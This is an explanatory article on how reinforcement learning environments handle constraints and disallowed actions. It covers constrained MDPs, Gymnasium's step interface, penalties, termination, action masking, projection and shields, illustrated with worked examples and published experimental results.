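# Constraints in reinforcement learning environments: disallowed actions, penalties and early termination

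## Background: rewards, constraints and the step function

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward over time. The reward is a number that the designer attaches to events in the task, such as +1 for each parcel a robot delivers. Many tasks also have constraints, which are requirements that the agent's behaviour must meet however much reward it could gain by breaking them. For example, a delivery robot must not injure people, even if driving through a crowd would be faster. A violation is a step or state in which the agent breaks a constraint. A disallowed action is any action the designer does not accept, whether it is impossible, against the rules or merely harmful.

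Most researchers connect their learning programs to tasks through a common software interface. OpenAI released it as Gym in 2016, and the Farama Foundation maintains its successor, Gymnasium. The interface passes rewards from the task to the learner but has no field for a disallowed action, so some designers block the action, some subtract a penalty from the reward, and some end the run. Other research changes the problem formulation to record violations as costs, separately from the reward.

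### Reward, return and value

The learning program is the *agent*, and whatever it acts on is the *environment*. At each step the agent receives an observation and picks an action, and the environment returns a new observation and a reward. The agent picks actions using a rule called its *policy*, which may choose one action outright or assign a probability to each. The *state* is everything about the environment that affects what happens next. If the agent can observe the whole state, the problem is a Markov decision process (MDP). A robot in a maze that sees only the corridor in front of it faces the harder, partially observed version.

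An *episode* is one run of the task, from a starting state to an end. The overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) defines a terminal state as one that leads only to itself and pays zero reward, so nothing after it can add to the total. The *return* is the sum of rewards over the episode, and designers often discount it. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, multiplies each reward once for every step of delay:

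G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 counts for 0.86 if it arrives after 15 steps and 0.84 after 17, so the agent does slightly better by reaching it sooner. At γ = 0, only the next reward counts. One can also read 1 − γ as the chance that the interaction ends at any given step, so γ = 0.99 corresponds to a horizon of roughly 100 steps.

Suppose a delivery robot loses 1 on every step and gains 10 when it delivers, with no discounting (γ = 1). Two routes lead from the depot to the customer. The direct route enters a forbidden area on step 2 and delivers on step 3, for a return of 10 − 3 = 7. The permitted route goes around the area and takes 8 steps, for a return of 10 − 8 = 2. The designer wants the robot to use the permitted route.

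A learner comes to prefer one route over the other by estimating a *value function*, the return it can expect from a state onward under a given policy. On the direct route, the robot has one step left when it is in the forbidden area. That step gives a reward of −1 + 10 = 9, so the value of being there is 9. The value is 8 one step earlier and 7 at the depot.

The learner could wait until each episode ends and average the returns. Most algorithms take a shortcut that follows from the definition. The return from now on equals the next reward plus γ times the return from the next state on, so the learner can put its current estimate of the next state's value, V(s′), in place of the rewards still to come. This is *bootstrapping*, and the number toward which the learner moves its estimate is the one-step target:

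r + γV(s′)

Suppose every estimate starts at zero and the robot repeats the direct route, setting each estimate equal to its target as it goes. After the first trip the estimate for the depot is −1, because the robot has seen one step's loss and still assigns zero to everything beyond it. Only the last state before delivery has the right value, 9. On the second trip the depot's estimate gets worse, to −2, while the state after step 1 picks up −1 + 9 = 8. On the third trip the depot reaches −1 + 8 = 7. The news of the delivery travels back one step per trip. (Real algorithms move only part of the way toward the target each time, so they need more trips.)

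Once the learner has tried both routes often enough, it compares their returns, 7 and 2, and takes the direct route. This choice correctly maximises the return, which includes no penalty for entering the forbidden area, so step 2 reduces it by 1 like every other step.

### What the step function returns

In Gymnasium the agent acts through a single function call:

```python
observation, reward, terminated, truncated, info = env.step(action)
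```

The Farama Foundation's *Env* reference page defines the five return values. The last column below shows what the call would return when the delivery robot enters the forbidden area, if the designer had done nothing about the constraint.

| Field | Meaning | Robot, step 2 of the direct route |
|---|---|---|
| `observation` | What the agent perceives after the action | The new position |
| `reward` | A number for the action just taken | −1 |
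| `terminated` | True if the task has reached a terminal state | False |
| `truncated` | True if something outside the task has cut the episode short, usually a time limit | False |
| `info` | A dictionary of extras for debugging, logging and sometimes learning | Empty |

None of the five values marks an action as "not allowed". The reward comes closest, since a designer can make it negative, but the robot also gets a negative reward for ordinary steps. A learner cannot tell from the number alone whether −1 is a penalty for time passing or for breaking a rule.

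The `terminated` flag has a similar ambiguity. The Farama Foundation's two examples of a terminal state are reaching the goal and moving into lava. The flag is True for both, so only the reward distinguishes success from failure. The flag does affect the one-step target. The Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium Terminated Truncated Step API* says that the learner drops the term γV(s′) after a terminal state but keeps it after a truncation. In CartPole, the beginner's task in the Farama Foundation's *Basic Usage*, the agent earns +1 for each step on which it keeps a pole upright on a moving cart. The episode terminates when the pole falls too far and truncates after 500 steps. The environment doesn't mark dropping the pole as a failure; the agent just earns no more reward.

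The remaining return value, `info`, is a dictionary to which a designer can add an entry whenever the robot enters the forbidden area. Some environments report costs this way. But a standard learning algorithm computes its targets from the rewards, observations and end flags, so an entry in `info` has no effect on training unless someone writes code that reads it.

The documentation describes the attribute `action_space` as the set of valid actions, meaning those the environment can process, whether or not the designer approves of the result. For CartPole the set is `Discrete(2)`, so the agent may send 0 or 1. *Gymnasium* (Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2024) matches this attribute to the set of actions in the mathematical definition of a decision process. The set is normally the same in every state, so it includes the robot's action "move forward" even at the edge of the forbidden area.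 A mathematical definition can also give each state its own available actions, as the blog post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) does by including a list of state-action pairs. The standard step call has no counterpart to that list.

### The constrained Markov decision process

Researchers who want the constraint inside the problem statement usually turn to the constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP. It extends an MDP with a second kind of number. Besides the reward r, every step yields a *cost* c that records violations, in the simplest case 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise. The designer chooses a limit d and asks for the policy that will

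maximise E[r₀ + r₁ + r₂ + …]  subject to  E[c₀ + c₁ + c₂ + …] ≤ d

where E is the average over the episodes that the policy produces, and either sum may carry a discount factor. With several requirements there are several costs, each with its own limit. For the robot, c is 1 on the step that enters the forbidden area and 0 on all others. The direct route then has a total cost of 1 and the permitted route a total cost of 0, and the designer's requirement is d = 0.

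The standard reference on constrained Markov decision processes (MDPs) is Eitan Altman's 1999 book *Constrained Markov Decision Processes*. Routledge describes its subject as a single controller with several objectives, such as short delays and high throughput. The controller optimises one objective and keeps the others within bounds. One of the worked examples is a queue with one server. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* gives the same definition using only rewards. One reward function is maximised, and the expected totals of the others must stay above a threshold. Reversing the signs of those other rewards turns them into costs with upper limits. An ordinary MDP is the special case with no extra reward functions.

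A limit d on expected cost differs from a preference for lower cost. While the expected cost is above d, no amount of reward makes up for it. Once the cost is at or below d, reducing it further has no benefit, and the policy should focus on increasing reward. Ray, Achiam and Amodei argue in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that this fits the way engineers already write safety requirements. A system is safe if it stays away from the hazards that lead to harm, and better performance can't compensate for failing to do so.

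Unlike an ordinary MDP, a CMDP may have no solution, because every policy may exceed the limit d. With a single cost, this is easy to check in a small, fully known problem by ignoring the reward, finding the policy with the lowest expected cost, and comparing that cost with d. The robot's problem passes this check, since the permitted route has cost 0. The check becomes much harder if the designer rules out policies that randomise. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* shows that deciding whether any deterministic policy meets the limits is NP-hard, by a reduction from the problem of finding a tour that visits every point of a network exactly once. The best policy in a CMDP may also have to randomise and may depend on where episodes start, whereas an ordinary MDP has a deterministic policy that is best from every starting state.

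Rich Sutton's reward hypothesis holds that a single reward signal can express whatever people mean by goals and purposes. On a narrow reading, the CMDP contradicts this by adding a separate cost signal. Ray and colleagues argue from the same hypothesis that if reward functions can express nearly any goal, then cost functions, which have the same form, can express nearly any limit.

### Forms a requirement can take

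The most popular way to make a requirement precise is to limit the expected total cost to at most d, partly because expected total cost has the same form as a value function, so existing algorithms can estimate it. This constraint is often not what the designer meant. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) describes seven formulations from the research literature, and a policy can satisfy some of them while failing others.

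Two hypothetical policies illustrate the differences. Policy A commits one violation, on step 2, in 10 of every 100 episodes. Policy B commits ten violations, on steps 2 to 11, in one of every 100 episodes and none in the other 99. Both average 0.1 violations per episode.

| Requirement | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Expected total cost at most 0.1 | Meets it (0.1) | Meets it (0.1) |
| At most one violation in every episode | Meets it | Fails (one episode has ten) |
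| Probability of any violation in an episode at most 5% | Fails (10%) | Meets it (1%) |
| Expected cost at each step at most 0.05 | Fails (0.1 on step 2) | Meets it (0.01 on steps 2 to 11) |
| No violation ever | Fails | Fails |

The average in the first row doesn't show how violations cluster. If ten violations in a row would wreck the machine, policy B is worse, but a designer who specified only the expected total couldn't tell this from the training target. For such cases, Ray and colleagues mention another variant that limits the expected cost over the worst fraction of outcomes.

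Some of these forms imply others. The probability that an episode contains any violation is at most the expected number of violations, so a limit of 0.05 on the undiscounted expected number guarantees a probability of at most 5%. This limit is stricter than necessary and would reject policy B, whose actual probability is 1%. Wachi and colleagues note that researchers often accept the stricter limit because the limit on probability is very hard to optimise directly. When the limit is zero, as in the robot's requirement, "d = 0", "probability at most 0" and "no violation ever" all select the same policies. This is because costs are never negative, so an expected total of 0 means that violations have probability 0.

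Discounting costs weakens a limit on their total. With a discount factor of 0.99, a violation a hundred steps into the episode counts for only about 0.37, so an agent could commit two of them and stay under a limit of 1. If the total is meant to count violations, the costs have to be undiscounted.

When an agent has a budget per episode, the right action depends on how much of the budget is left. An agent that may enter a muddy patch three times should treat the patch differently after the third entry than before the first, although the patch looks the same. Sun, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Exploration by Solving Early Terminated MDP*, point out that the state must therefore include the remaining budget and the remaining time. Wachi and colleagues use the same method to turn a budget into a limit at every step, so that the next action may not use more than what remains. When no violation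 is acceptable, which Sun and colleagues call the binary case, the agent doesn't need this information. Sun and colleagues often train on a budget task as if its budget were zero, which is simpler and performs well on most standard benchmarks but fails when the agent cannot do the task without using some of the budget.

Limits at every step matter most when the cost varies by degree, as with a car's speed. A car can have a low average speed over a journey and still go dangerously fast at times. The threshold also has to change along the road because the legal limit does.

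Some requirements are not based on a running count. Wachi and colleagues mention limits on the variance of the return, which are useful in finance, and rules written in temporal logic or plain language. Another proposal is that the agent should enter only states from which it can get back. Ray and colleagues accept this as a rule of thumb for some robots but object to it as a definition of safety, because it forbids good irreversible actions as well as bad ones.

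A requirement may apply only to the finished policy, or also to every action during training. In a simulator, applying it only to the finished policy is usually enough, because a simulated robot can enter the forbidden area repeatedly without harm. A physical robot that learns on the job cannot. If an agent can discover the forbidden area only by driving into it, it cannot meet a requirement of zero violations from the first episode. To meet that requirement, it needs some prior knowledge, such as a map, a safe starting policy or a model of the robot's motion.

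Wachi and colleagues tabulate which methods have a proof of safety and when the proof applies. Among the methods that learn by interaction under a limit on expected total cost, only one has a guarantee that covers training, and several of the best known have no formal guarantee even for the final policy. Among the methods for a fixed limit that must hold with certainty at every step, seven of eight have a guarantee that covers training too. Learning offline, from a fixed set of records, avoids violations during training because the agent takes no actions while it learns. Where violations during training matter but some are tolerable, Ray and colleagues recommend reporting the average cost over the whole of training, since two runs can end with equally careful policies after causing very different amounts of damage.

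### Loose and tight constraints

Some constraints only require behavior that the reward already encourages. Sun and colleagues call a constraint *loose* if the best unconstrained policy satisfies it anyway, and *tight* if that policy breaks it. Their example of a loose constraint is that simulated walking robots, which earn reward for moving forward, must not fall. A fallen robot makes no progress, so the fastest policy stays upright even without the constraint. Their example of a tight constraint is avoiding lava that lies between the start and the goal. The shortest path runs through the lava, and an agent trained without the constraint will take it.

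A constraint is loose if it does not bind under the best policy, but a learner takes time to find that policy. The walking robot may fall thousands of times first, so a loose constraint can still be a serious problem if it binds during training.

Whether a constraint is tight or loose depends on the task as well as the rule. The delivery robot's constraint is tight because the direct route returns 7 and the permitted route returns 2. If the permitted route took only two steps, it would return 8, and the same rule would be loose. Changing the delivery bonus would change both returns equally and leave the constraint as tight as before. In larger tasks there are too many routes to compare, so the practical test is to train an agent on the reward alone and count its violations. Ray and colleagues ran this test on Safety Gym, their suite of simulated robot tasks with hazards, to make sure that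 good performance there did not automatically produce safe behaviour.

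## What environments do with a disallowed action, and how to block one

Suppose the delivery robot's action space is `Discrete(3)`, where 0 moves it forward, 1 turns it left and 2 turns it right. If a bug in the learning program sends 7, the action is *out of range*, and the environment doesn't define it. If the robot sends 0 while facing a wall, the action is in range but impossible in that state. Here, such actions are called *illegal*, as are moves that break the rules of a board game. If the robot sends 0 at the edge of the forbidden area, the action is in range and will succeed, but it is *unwanted* because the designer doesn't want the robot to make that move.

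An environment normally declares one action space for all its states, so the space rules out only out-of-range actions. *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Huang and Ontañón, 2020) describes how designers of strategy games pool every action that is available in some state into one large set, most of which is illegal at any given moment. The set for the video game Dota 2 has 1,837,080 actions. One of them is buying an item, which is illegal whenever the player lacks the gold.

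A designer could try to change the action space during a game. PettingZoo, the Farama Foundation's interface for tasks with several agents, allows this, and a code comment in its *Tutorial* on action masking identifies the line to remove if the spaces change over time. But most learners build a neural network with one output per action before training starts, and a space that grew or shrank would no longer fit the network. Rules that depend on the state therefore need another mechanism.

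### Where Gymnasium tests the action

Even for out-of-range actions, Gymnasium leaves most of the work to the individual environment. The Farama Foundation's reference page for `step` documents no check on the action and no error for a bad one. When a user creates CartPole with `gym.make`, the environment comes inside three layers of code called wrappers, and each wrapper receives the action before the environment does. The source code of Gymnasium shows what they do with it:

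- `TimeLimit` passes the action on, counts the step and sets `truncated` when the limit arrives.
- `OrderEnforcing` raises an error if the caller steps before resetting, and otherwise passes the action on.
- `PassiveEnvChecker` runs some checks during the first step of its life. It passes every later action straight through.

From the second step onward, then, no default wrapper compares the action with the action space.

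Designers can also test a new environment with the function `check_env`, which Gymnasium recommends running after every change. It checks that the observations from a reset lie in the declared observation space. But it only sends actions sampled from the declared action space, so an environment that doesn't handle actions outside that space can still pass. This is easy to overlook in Python, where an invalid action may not cause an error. If the robot's environment looks up each move in a list of three, the action 7 causes an error, but −1 selects the last item and the robot turns right.

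OpenAI held the environments that came with the old Gym to a stricter standard. Qodo's *Validating Action Space Dimensions and Boundaries in OpenAI Gym* reproduces the test file. For each environment with a discrete space, the test sends the number just above the largest valid one and requires an exception. For each environment with a continuous `Box` space, an action 100 units beyond a bound must lead to the same observation as an action at the bound. Environments that simulate robots in the MuJoCo physics engine must raise an error if the action has the wrong number of components. An environment written by someone else has these safeguards only if its author adds similar code.

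### Six responses

An error is the right response to an out-of-range action, because the cause is almost always a bug that the programmer needs to fix. PettingZoo's `AssertOutOfBoundsWrapper` stops the program when an action lies outside the action space. An error is much less useful for illegal and unwanted actions. An agent that learns by trial and error will try them many times, and the run would stop at the first one without the agent learning anything from it.

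Learners with continuous actions routinely go out of range because many of them draw the action from a bell curve, which has no upper or lower limit. In *ARS produces actions outside of `action_space` bounds*, a post on the forum of the Ray software library, a user reports an extreme case, with actions as far out as ±60 in a space from −3 to 3. The common response is to clip the action, replacing each out-of-range number with the nearest one in range. For example, Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, takes three joint commands, each between −1 and 1. Gymnasium's `ClipAction` wrapper changes the command [5, −2, 0] to [1, −1, 0]. PettingZoo's clipping wrapper also logs a warning.

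Clipping suits a motor, because a motor given a torque command above its limit delivers the most it can. It makes less sense in a discrete space, where nearby numbers can stand for unrelated actions. If the highest valid action is 2, which means "turn right", clipping changes a 7 to a 2, but there is no reason why a robot that sends 7 should turn right. Clipping also doesn't help with illegal or unwanted actions, because they are already in range.

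The simplest way to handle an illegal action is to ignore it. In Gymnasium's *Taxi*, a taxi on a 5 × 5 grid has to fetch a passenger and deliver them to one of four marked locations. It loses 1 on each ordinary step and gains 20 for the delivery. If it drives into a wall, it stays where it is and gets the usual −1. The agent has to learn from the wasted step that the move was pointless, which works only if wasted steps lower its return, whether through a step penalty, discounting or a time limit.

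Taxi gives a penalty for other illegal actions. Trying to pick up or drop off the passenger in the wrong place brings a reward of −10 instead of the usual −1, so it is 9 worse than hitting a wall. The episode continues. A taxi that delivers the passenger on its thirteenth step, with no mistakes, has a return of −12 + 20 = 8. One illegal pick-up along the way adds a step and lowers the return to −2. The taxi gains nothing from an illegal pick-up, so even a small penalty gives it a reason to stop. The delivery robot, however, gains 5 by taking a short cut through the forbidden area, so a penalty would have to outweigh that gain.

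Taxi also provides a list of which actions will change the state. This list is the `action_mask` entry in the `info` dictionary, with a 1 for each action that will change the state and a 0 for each of the others. Gymnasium's *v0.25.0 Release notes* introduced this convention, recommending that developers return a mask in `info` and adding an option to draw random actions only from those that a mask allows. Taxi's mask allows actions that change the state even if they aren't sensible, such as setting the passenger down again where the taxi picked them up.

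A mask only gives the learner information about which actions are allowed. The environment carries out whatever action it receives, so the mask blocks nothing if the learner ignores it. In PettingZoo's tutorial, a guard on a 7 × 7 grid chases a prisoner who is trying to reach an escape cell. The mask is meant to keep the guard off that cell, but the `step` function checks only for the edges of the grid, so a guard that ignores the mask can walk onto the escape cell.

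The guard's mask has a second problem that changes the task. The code compares columns and rows separately, so if the escape cell is in column 3, row 4 (counting from 0), the mask blocks every move into column 3 or row 4. The guard starts in the corner at column 6, row 6 and, if it obeys the mask, can never leave the six cells in columns 4 to 6 and rows 5 and 6. The prisoner starts in the opposite corner and can walk to the escape cell without any risk of meeting the guard. Training cannot reveal the mistake, whatever the learning algorithm, because the guard never tries the blocked moves.

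The harshest response is to end the game. PettingZoo provides `TerminateIllegalWrapper` for this, and most of its turn-based environments include it by default. Suppose a player in tic-tac-toe marks an occupied square, and the designer has set the wrapper's one parameter, `illegal_reward`, to −1. The source code in PettingZoo handles the move as follows:

1. It fetches the mask that came with the player's latest observation, or the one in `info` if the observation has no room for it. If there is no mask at all, it raises an error.
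2. It looks up the chosen square in the mask and finds a 0. It logs a warning and doesn't pass the move to the game, so the board stays as it was.
3. It resets the player's running total of reward to 0 and marks the game as over for both players. (It sets both end flags, although an illegal move is not a truncation.)
4. It sets both players' rewards to 0, then changes the offender's to −1.

If the mask has a 1 for the square, the wrapper passes the move to the game unchanged. The documentation says a player who makes an illegal move loses, but the opponent gets 0 instead of the reward for a win. A player who is about to lose can therefore make an illegal move to deny the opponent that reward without lowering their own, which is −1 either way.

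### Masking a policy's probabilities

All the responses above, except the mask, happen after the agent has chosen an action. Blocking keeps a disallowed action from reaching the environment. With discrete actions, this usually means applying the mask inside the learner, and the method depends on the type of learner.

Policy-gradient methods adjust a policy directly, making an action more likely when the return after it is high. The policy is usually a neural network that produces one score, or *logit*, for each action. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by their sum. To mask an action, the learner replaces its logit with a large negative number, such as −100,000,000, before applying softmax. Raising e to that power gives effectively zero, so the action's probability is effectively zero too.

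Suppose the robot is at the edge of the forbidden area and its network gives forward, left and right the logits 2, 1 and 0. The last two columns show how the learner would adjust each logit if the robot turned left and got a return of 1. For the chosen action, the adjustment is one minus its probability. For every other action it is minus the probability. (The learner then multiplies these by a small step size.)

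| Action | Logit | Probability | Masked logit | Masked probability | Adjustment without mask | Adjustment with mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward | 2 | 0.665 | −100,000,000 | 0 | −0.665 | 0 |
| Left | 1 | 0.245 | 1 | 0.731 | +0.755 | +0.269 |
| Right | 0 | 0.090 | 0 | 0.269 | −0.090 | −0.269 |

Without the mask, the robot would move forward into the forbidden area two times out of three. The mask divides all the probability between left and right, in the same proportion as before. The adjustment for forward is zero, so the robot learns nothing about moving forward in this state.

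Huang and Ontañón prove that masking produces a valid policy gradient, even though the mask comes from outside the network. In any one state, the mask either leaves a logit alone or replaces it with a constant, and both operations are differentiable. The masked policy's probabilities therefore depend smoothly on the network, and the adjustments in the last column are that policy's true gradient. The proof requires the learner to use the masked probabilities both to choose the action and to compute the update.

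A mask must leave at least one action available. If the learner masks all three of the robot's actions, their logits all become −100,000,000. Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so it gives each action a probability of one third, and the robot picks a disallowed action at random.

The library SB3 Contrib includes a masked version of proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used policy-gradient algorithm. It accepts several kinds of discrete action space but not `Box` spaces. Users have to evaluate the trained agent with special versions of the library's evaluation tools, because the standard ones don't apply the mask.

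### Masking in Q-learning

Q-learning has no explicit policy. It keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the return from taking action a in state s and acting well afterwards, and it usually takes the action with the highest estimate. Now and then it takes a random action in order to explore. After each step it moves its estimate toward the target

r + γ max Q(s′, a′)

where the maximum is over the actions a′ available in the next state. Gymnasium's *Action Masking in the Taxi Environment* applies the mask in three places: to the random choice, to the choice of the highest estimate, and to the maximum in the target.

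The mask in the target is the easiest to forget, because the agent still chooses only allowed actions without it. Suppose all estimates start at zero, and after some training the next state has estimates of −3 for left and −2 for right. Forward is masked there, so the agent has never tried it and its estimate is still 0. With γ = 1 and a reward of −1, the correct target is −1 − 2 = −3. If the learner takes the maximum over all three actions, it uses the 0 for forward and gets −1. It then overrates the path that leads to this state, as if the robot could move forward there.

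Ordinary untried actions also start at 0, but the agent eventually tries them and corrects the estimate. It never tries a masked action, so that estimate stays at 0. In a task where every return is negative, such as finding an exit with a reward of −1 per step, 0 is too high, and bootstrapping spreads the error to earlier states.

Gymnasium's tutorial trains Q-learning on Taxi with and without the mask, over 12 random seeds and 5,000 episodes each. It reports that masking makes learning faster and steadier but gives the comparison only as a plot. (The same code skips the update on an episode's last step, which is a separate mistake.)

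### Masks compared with penalties

Huang and Ontañón measured how much masking helps in μRTS, a small real-time strategy game in which the agent's worker had to harvest resources. The agent got +1 for each resource harvested and another +1 for bringing it back to base. Games lasted at most 200 steps. Each action had eight parts. The first chose a cell of the map, and the action was valid only if that cell held a unit the agent could command. There were usually two such units, a worker and the base, so a random choice was less likely to be valid on a larger map.

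They trained agents with PPO for 500,000 steps on four map sizes. Some agents had a mask over the choice of unit and the choice of target to attack. Others had no mask and received a penalty of 0, 0.01, 0.1 or 1 for each invalid action. After training, they also tested the masked agents without the mask. The table gives the average return in the last ten episodes, over four random seeds.

| Map | Chance that a random cell holds a usable unit | With mask | Best result with any penalty | Trained with mask, tested without |
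|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 | 12.5% | 40.00 | 40.00 | 33.53 |
| 10 × 10 | 2% | 40.00 | 0.50 | 25.93 |
| 16 × 16 | 0.8% | 40.00 | 1.00 | 17.32 |
| 24 × 24 | 0.3% | 40.00 | 0.50 | 17.37 |

On the smallest map, a penalty of 0.01 worked as well as the mask, though it took longer. On the larger maps, no penalty worked because the agents hardly ever found a reward to learn from. On the 10 × 10 map, agents with a penalty of 1 took about 17,000 steps to get their first reward, against about 250 for masked agents.

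The penalised agents failed in different ways depending on the size of the penalty. With a penalty of 1 on the 10 × 10 map, they stopped choosing invalid units altogether but harvested nothing. With a penalty of 0, which amounts to the "do nothing" response, agents on the 24 × 24 map spent about 198 of their 200 steps choosing invalid cells.

Masking had an advantage in this comparison because the mask identifies the cells that hold the agent's units, which is a large part of what the penalised agents had to discover. The experiment is a strong argument for masking when a designer can specify that information. It is much weaker evidence about unwanted actions. An invalid action in μRTS doesn't benefit the agent, so the penalties never had to outweigh a reward for taking one.

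### Why unmasked agents get stuck

The low chance of finding a valid action is one reason for the failures. Zabounidis, Siegelmann and colleagues (2026) identify another in *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms*. In their example, an agent must walk down a corridor to a staircase and then choose "descend". That action is invalid everywhere in the corridor and wastes time, so each update lowers its logit. Because a neural network uses the same parameters for all states, the updates also lower the logit at the staircase, where the agent has never been.

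Suppose the network represents the staircase and the corridor so similarly that each update lowering the logit of "descend" by 0.1 in the corridor also lowers it by 0.08 at the staircase. After 50 such updates, the logit at the staircase has fallen by 4, which multiplies the odds of choosing "descend" by e⁻⁴, or about 0.018. If the agent initially had 43 equally likely actions, the probability of "descend" drops from 2.3% to about 0.04%, so the agent will almost certainly do something else when it reaches the staircase.

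Zabounidis and colleagues prove a bound of this kind for policies with fixed features, and they also observed the effect in deep networks. In Craftax, a survival game with 43 actions, the probability of "descend" at staircases fell below 0.01% within 50 million frames and stayed below 1% for more than 100 million. In their formula, the probability falls faster when the action looks worse relative to the alternatives, so a larger penalty would suppress the action sooner. Many algorithms add a bonus for keeping the policy random, but Zabounidis and colleagues note that this doesn't directly protect actions at states the agent hasn't visited. Masking does, because a masked action gets an adjustment of zero. A Q-learning table like the one for Taxi doesn't have the problem, since each state has its own entries.

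The harm was temporary in Craftax. With the strongest of three network designs, unmasked agents ended training with a return of 43.9, against 45.6 for masked agents. The gap is far smaller than in μRTS, which suggests that an agent can recover from the suppression with enough training.

Removing the mask after training showed the opposite pattern. In μRTS, the masked agents kept between two fifths and four fifths of their return. In Craftax, return fell from 45.6 to −0.9. Masking had left the network with no reason to learn when an action is valid, and its internal representations of valid and invalid states remained very similar. One likely reason for the difference is that the μRTS mask covered only two of the eight parts of an action, so those agents could still make invalid choices in the other six and had to learn something about validity. Even so, without the mask they chose an invalid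 cell between 129 and 165 times per game on the three larger maps.

An agent that has never entered a forbidden area because a mask blocked it has not learned to avoid the area. It needs the same mask wherever it is deployed, so the mask is part of the finished system.

### Projection and shields

A mask needs a list of actions, which a continuous space doesn't have. The designer can instead define a set of safe actions and replace each unsafe action with the nearest safe one. This is called *projection*. Clipping is a special case in which the safe set is the declared range.

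Suppose the robot sets its speed in two directions, x and y, each between −1 and 1 metres per second, and its controller runs once a second. The edge of the forbidden area crosses the floor diagonally, so the robot stays out during the next second as long as x + y is at most 1. The agent proposes (0.9, 0.5). Both numbers are in range, and clipping would leave them alone, but their sum is 1.4. The nearest safe point lies straight back from the edge, so projection splits the excess of 0.4 equally and subtracts 0.2 from each, giving (0.7, 0.3). In general, for a limit of the form g · a ≤ h, the projection of an unsafe proposal a is

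a − ((g · a − h) / ‖g‖²) g

Here g is (1, 1), h is 1 and ‖g‖² is 2. With several limits, or curved ones, the program must solve a small optimisation problem at each step.

Checking only the next step is not always enough. Suppose a faster robot can change its speed by at most one cell per step, and it is moving at 2 cells per step with 4 free cells ahead of it. If it speeds up to 3, it will still be outside the forbidden area after the next step, with 1 free cell left. But it can then slow only to 2, so it will enter the forbidden area on the following step. If it stays at 2, it will have 2 free cells left, which is enough to slow to 1 and then stop. A one-step check would allow both choices, although only staying at 2 is safe.

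A *shield* is a program that looks ahead in this way. It sits between the agent and the environment and uses a model of how the environment responds to actions. It allows an action only if, according to the model, there will still be a safe way to continue afterward. Otherwise, it substitutes a safe action. A shield can instead test all the actions before the agent chooses and produce a mask that excludes the unsafe ones. Either way, the agent obeys the constraint from the first episode, provided the model is right.

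Zabounidis and colleagues cite a 2024 proof by Theile and colleagues that, with a perfect model, a CMDP reduces to an ordinary MDP, so the learning problem no longer includes the constraint. In the delivery robot example, once a shield blocks every entry to the forbidden area, the direct route no longer exists and the best remaining return is 2. Any standard algorithm can then find the permitted route without a penalty or a cost limit. The model can sometimes come from physics. Zabounidis and colleagues also cite Liu and colleagues (2025), who derived masks for robotic assembly from physical laws, so the robot needed no additional trials to find out which actions to block.

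### Proposed and executed actions

When a clip, a projection or a shield changes an action, the environment executes a different action from the one the agent proposed. The step function returns neither action. PettingZoo's clipping wrapper, for instance, leaves the return values unchanged, so a learner that relies on them alone can't detect the clipping.

Clipping can stop the agent from learning about the size of its actions. If the range ends at 3, proposals of 10, 20 and 30 all have the same effect and the same reward, so the reward doesn't push the agent back toward the range. The Ray user with actions of ±60 had hoped to use the size of an action as a measure of the agent's confidence, and couldn't decide what such values meant.

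A shield may mislead the learner about what an action does. Suppose the robot proposes forward, the shield substitutes left, and the robot goes on to deliver its parcel. If the learner records "forward", it credits forward with the result of turning left. The two actions then look equally good in that state, so the robot may keep proposing forward and would drive into the forbidden area if someone removed the shield.

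Recording the proposed action gives correct values as long as the shield stays in place, because it treats the shield as part of the environment, as if forward meant "turn left" at that spot. Taxi's optional rain setting is similar. The taxi moves in the intended direction with probability 80% and otherwise slips to one side, and the learner correctly values the intended move by the average of what follows. (Gymnasium 1.3.0, released in April 2026, corrected this option, which had not behaved as documented.) A designer who wants the agent to stop relying on the shield can subtract a small amount from the reward each time the shield intervenes.

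The alternative is to record the executed action. This is straightforward for Q-learning, which can learn from actions it did not choose. The learner updates its estimate for left, leaves its estimate for forward unchanged, and excludes forward from the maximum.

Policy-gradient methods need more care, because their updates depend on the probability of the recorded action. With the logits from the earlier example, the robot proposes forward with probability 0.665 and left with probability 0.245. If the shield turns every forward into left, the robot turns left with probability 0.910. A learner that records "left" and uses 0.245 is therefore using a probability that doesn't match how often the robot turns left.

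Huang and Ontañón tested this kind of error, which they called "naive" masking. They chose actions from the masked probabilities but computed the updates from the unmasked ones. The agents still did well. On the smallest map, they got a return of 59.61, better than agents with correct masking, because they learned to cross the map and harvest extra resources. But the policy changed much more between updates than PPO is designed to allow. On the largest map, agents needed 49% of the training time to solve the task, compared with 18% with correct masking. The good returns on easy maps would make this error hard to notice.

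To avoid the confusion, the wrapper that changes an action can add the executed one to `info`, and the learning program can store it.

### Knowing which actions to block

The information needed to block an illegal action is usually available. For example, the code that moves the taxi already tests for walls, so it can produce a mask with little extra work. To block an unwanted action, the designer has to supply the information, for example as a map of the forbidden area. This information is often available in a simulator but not on a physical robot.

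An agent can also learn to predict which actions to block. Zabounidis and colleagues trained Craftax agents with a correct mask while also training the network to predict that mask from its observations. They count an action as valid only if it is both possible and safe, so in principle the prediction could cover unwanted actions such as walking into lava. After training, the agent used its own predictions in place of the mask. Its return was 43.2, compared with −0.9 for an agent with neither a mask nor predictions, and 43.9 for an agent that had never had a mask. To reach 43.2, the training concentrated on prediction errors that would change what the agent did. When it gave equal weight to errors on every action, the return was only 21.2.

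This result is good enough for a game, but it would not satisfy a requirement of zero violations. A predicted mask that wrongly allowed a disallowed action on 1% of steps, independently, would have a 63% chance of doing so at least once in 100 steps. The method also needs correct masks during training, so somebody must already know which actions are bad in the simulator, even if nobody can tell on the physical robot.

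A designer who is unsure can block every doubtful action, but blocking too much can make the task impossible. If the map of the forbidden area is one cell too wide and closes off the permitted route, the robot can never deliver and loses 1 on every step.

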